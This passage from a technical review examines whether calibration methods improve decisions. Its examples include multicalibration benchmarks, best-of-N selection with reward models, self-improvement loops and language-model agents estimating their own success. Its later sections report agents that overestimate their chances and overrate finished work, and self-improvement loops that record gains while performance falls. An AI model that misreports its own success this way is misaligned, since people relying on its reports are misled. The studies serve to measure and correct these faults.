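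The researchers also tried enforcing full calibration, which in theory should have been at least as good. With a flexible forecasting model, it made both the self-assessments and the decisions worse. Their explanation is that few cases share similar forecasts, so there was too little data to correct each forecast.

Self-assessments improve more than decisions for two reasons, both seen in the umbrella forecasts. Correcting an error far from the cutoff changes the agent's expectations without changing its action, and a small error near the cutoff does little harm even when it does change the action. The networks in these studies were already fairly accurate, so most of their errors probably had little effect on how good their decisions were.

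### Combining models and acting cautiously

The methods of Globus-Harris and colleagues for combining several models improved payoffs more, but only on artificial data. In each of four set-ups, an agent divided its resources among four options with unknown returns. In two set-ups, each of four models could predict only one of the returns and gave the average for the rest. In the other two, each of five models worked for only one group of cases. The agent also had either a limit on risk or simple limits on how much it could put into certain options. The models were trained on 10,000 cases, and the correction used 400 more.

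In all four set-ups, the predicted payoff converged to the realised payoff, and both methods beat the best of the original models. The first method, which follows the corrected model with the highest estimate, reached the best possible payoff in three set-ups and came very close in the fourth. The second, which maintains only one predictor, did less well. In one set-up it barely beat the original models, but it took 3.8 minutes there, while the first method took 83.

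The method would probably do worse on new cases than these results suggest. The "best possible" payoff is what someone who already knew the outcomes, including their random noise, would earn. No predictor could match that on new cases unless the noise was negligible, but a correction that runs for thousands of rounds on 400 cases can learn the noise in those cases. The paper describes no separate test data, so the experiments confirm that the loop works as proved on the data it corrects, but they don't show how much of the gain would carry over to new data. The corrected models also ended up recommending nearly the same plans, so by then it hardly mattered which one the agent followed.

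Kiyani and colleagues trained ordinary neural networks on two real data sets, then compared best-responding to the predictions with their own cautious rule, which allows for the errors that ordinary training leaves. In one task, a bicycle-sharing company sets its capacity at 80%, 100% or 120% of normal before it knows the day's demand. In the other, an investor chooses how much to put into housing in different parts of California. Both tasks used invented payoff functions.

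| Average payoff | Bicycles, best response | Bicycles, cautious rule | Housing, best response | Housing, cautious rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test data | 0.474 | 0.463 | 0.216 | 0.207 |
| Worst case for the best response | 0.393 | 0.412 | 0.155 | 0.166 |
| Worst case for the cautious rule | 0.402 | 0.410 | 0.160 | 0.164 |

Caution cost about 2% of the payoff in the first task and 4% in the second, and gained about 5% and 7% in the worst case for the best response. The worst cases are not observations, though. Kiyani and colleagues changed the outcomes in the most harmful way that the networks' calibration allowed, and the experiment doesn't show how often anything similar happens. On the data as they were, best-responding did better, even though nobody had made the networks decision-calibrated. (The bicycle data cover two years of days, of which only about 150 were in the test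 set, so some of that difference may be chance.)

### Does multicalibration help models that are already good?

The largest independent test suggests that multicalibration algorithms often don't help. In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) ran these algorithms more than 40,000 times on tables of data about people, such as census and credit records, and about 1,700 times on images and text. They chose between 10 and 20 groups for each data set, usually by race, age, education or words in the text, and measured the calibration error in the worst group.

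The table gives some of their results for the original algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues. The comparison in the last column is isotonic regression, which doesn't use the groups.

| Model and data | Worst-group error, uncorrected | After multicalibration | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, medical visits | 0.086 | 0.104 | 0.089 |
| Naive Bayes, medical visits | 0.287 | 0.104 | 0.122 |
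| Language model (DistilBERT), toxic comments | 0.060 | 0.043 | 0.032 |
| Neural network (ResNet-56), product reviews | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.078 |

Simple neural networks, random forests and logistic regression were usually well calibrated already, and multicalibration improved them little on most tabular datasets. It greatly improved naive Bayes, a crude method that treats all inputs as unrelated, but isotonic regression gave most of the same benefit. Multicalibration was more useful for images and text, where it reduced the worst-group error in five of six experiments. In one of them, the error of a network that detects tumours in tissue samples fell from 0.07 to 0.02.

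The correction can also reduce accuracy, partly because it needs data that could otherwise have gone into training. Accuracy fell from 86.7% to 84.8% for the product reviews. For the neural network that predicts medical visits, accuracy fell from 86.4% to 83.5% and the worst-group error rose.

*MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) reports better results from Meta, where hundreds of models in live products use the method. Engineers don't have to list any groups. The method fits decision trees that predict the model's remaining errors from the features of the case and the model's prediction, adds the result to the prediction, and repeats. Because the trees can split on the prediction, they can find sets such as "new tasks with a prediction above 60%", which ordinary groups miss.

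In live comparisons on 27 models, 24 did significantly better with this correction than with Platt scaling, which fits a single S-shaped curve to the predictions. On another platform, Tax and colleagues compared 120 models with and without the correction. The median reduction was 54% in calibration error but only 1.4% in log loss, a general measure of prediction quality. A later round with 65 models gave similar medians. For a tenth of the models, calibration error rose by at least 8% in the first round and at least 26% in the second. Tax and colleagues looked into some of the bad results and mostly found mistakes in the set-up, such as training and test data from different populations.

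The two studies conflict less than they seem to. On 11 public data sets, Tax and colleagues reduced multicalibration error by an average of 56%, starting from logistic regression, a method that Hansen and colleagues found hard to improve. But Tax and colleagues measured error in standard errors, so even a tiny bias looks large in a data set with millions of rows. Their biggest reduction, 93%, was on a data set with 3.2 million rows, and they achieved only 3% on the smallest, which had about 11,000. Hansen and colleagues measured the size of the bias itself, on data sets with at most about 200,000 rows, and considered far fewer groups.

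Correcting a predictor can change the sets that need checking, so one correction may not be enough. In the public tests, stopping after the first round more than doubled the remaining error on six of the 11 data sets. On four of the largest data sets, the method ran for 20 to 35 rounds.

To know how well it will do, an agent needs to know the error of its predictions on the cases it selects. Hansen and colleagues deliberately chose groups by features alone, so their results don't measure this error. Meta's public tests come closer because they measure the largest bias over any range of predictions within any group, which covers every cutoff within those groups. But neither study specifies payoffs. Meta's live comparisons show that the corrected models predict better, but they don't measure how much anyone gains by acting on the predictions.

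### Picking the best of many answers

Language models make the selection problem worse because a computer can generate hundreds of answers to one question and return only the one that looks best. The usual method, best-of-N, scores N answers with a second model, called a reward model, and returns the one with the highest score. With 64 answers, the returned answer's score is in the top 1% of the score distribution about half the time, so a reward model can be accurate on nearly all answers and still be wrong about the ones it selects.

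Suppose answers with scores in the top 1% are correct 30% of the time and all others are correct 60% of the time. A random answer is correct 59.7% of the time, so the lower accuracy of top-scoring answers barely affects the average. But when the highest-scoring answer is selected, it is correct only 46% of the time with 64 candidates and 32% with 256.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, looked for such faults in real reward models. They prove that generating more candidates can lower the quality of the selected answer only if the share of correct answers falls somewhere as the score rises. They then generated 256 answers to each problem in two mathematics sets and scored them with four reward models. When the reward models saw both question and answer, none showed a statistically clear decline. One did show a decline when it saw only the answers to the harder set. The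 answers it selected were most accurate with four candidates and 6 percentage points less accurate with 256. Answers in the top 1% of its scores were correct 3 percentage points less often than average. The decline disappeared when a placeholder replaced the missing question, so the unusual format at least partly caused it.

Across 65 combinations of task and reward model in public data, failures were rare, and all of them were in code generation. Checking the highest-scoring answers in one half of the data predicted where limiting the number of candidates would help in the other half, but only about as well as the reward model's ordinary ranking accuracy did. The data had only 32 answers per question, too few to learn much about a fault in the top 1%.

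The results of Gui and colleagues are encouraging about an agent's choices, but they don't show whether the agent judges those choices accurately. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so the results would be the same if every score were twice as high. An agent can pick good answers and still be overconfident about them, like the system in *StartLux-Decision* that chose the best of 32 candidates.

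*Poolwise* (2026) compares nine scoring models by the quality of the responses each selects when it keeps the top-scoring 30% across many questions. Choosing the scorer by this measure, rather than by how well it ranks responses to the same question, raised the helpfulness of the selected responses by 0.04 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The gain disappeared without the 57 questions whose four responses all had the same rating. Recalibrating the scores changed helpfulness by between −0.011 and +0.018 points, so better calibration hardly affected the choices, as with skin lesions and hospital stays.

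Overestimates can do more damage when a system acts on them repeatedly. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) analyses systems that propose changes to themselves, test each one and keep the change with the best result. The overestimate has the same form as in the optimizer's curse, but accepting only changes with a positive result can make it larger. Suppose a change lowers performance by 1 point, and the test's noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point. The change passes in about 16% of tests. When it does, it appears to raise performance by 0.53 points on average, an overestimate of 1.53 points, even though the test is unbiased. If most proposals are harmful, a system can record a series of improvements while its performance falls.

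### Agents that estimate their own success

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested agents whose payoffs depended on their own predictions. They offered language models a series of nine programming contracts, each of which paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. Each model estimated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could do about half of them. Accepting every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, and perfect foresight would earn $0.50 per contract offered.

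All of the models overestimated their chances of success and so accepted too many contracts, though their decisions made sense given their estimates. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour after failures, and its profit stayed near zero. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of the contracts, and its profit rose. It had become more cautious but no better at telling which tasks it could do.

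Caution can help because overconfident estimates may still rank tasks correctly. Suppose an agent gives itself a 90% chance on tasks where its true chance is 70%, and a 70% chance on tasks where its true chance is 30%, and both kinds are equally common. It accepts every contract, expecting to earn $0.60 on each, but earns nothing on average. Its estimates average 80% and it succeeds half the time, so the audit-and-patch loop would lower both estimates by 30 points, to 60% and 40%. The agent would then accept only the first kind and earn $0.20 per contract offered. The correction improves its decisions as well as its self-assessment because the original error had pushed half of the estimates over the cutoff.

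In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues had ten models try to fix real software problems and asked each model for a new estimate of its chance of success after every step. All of the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so. Only four of the ten models were significantly better at telling success from failure at the end than at the beginning. These models are from 2024 and 2025, and current ones succeed at such tasks far more often, so the size of the errors may be out of date.

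Agents can also be overconfident when they judge finished work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), a Gemini model had the largest gap, predicting success in 77% of cases when the true rate was 22%. Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs tended to give the best calibration, but it was still overconfident.

An agent's estimates can look informative without helping it choose between plans. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) examines agents that state their confidence at each step while doing household tasks in a text-based simulation. For an agent with 7 billion parameters, a step from a successful attempt had higher confidence than a step from a failed one 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But a rule that ignores the agent's estimates and gives later steps less confidence scored 82%, because successful and failed attempts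 differ in length.

The fairer test for an agent that has to pick a plan compares different attempts at the same task. On that test, the 7-billion-parameter agent scored 66%, with a margin of error extending almost to the 50% expected from guessing. A larger, 14-billion-parameter agent scored 45%, no better than guessing. The larger agent's confidence over whole attempts had scored 79% when the comparison mixed different tasks. It could apparently tell easy tasks from hard ones, but not which of its own attempts at a task would work.
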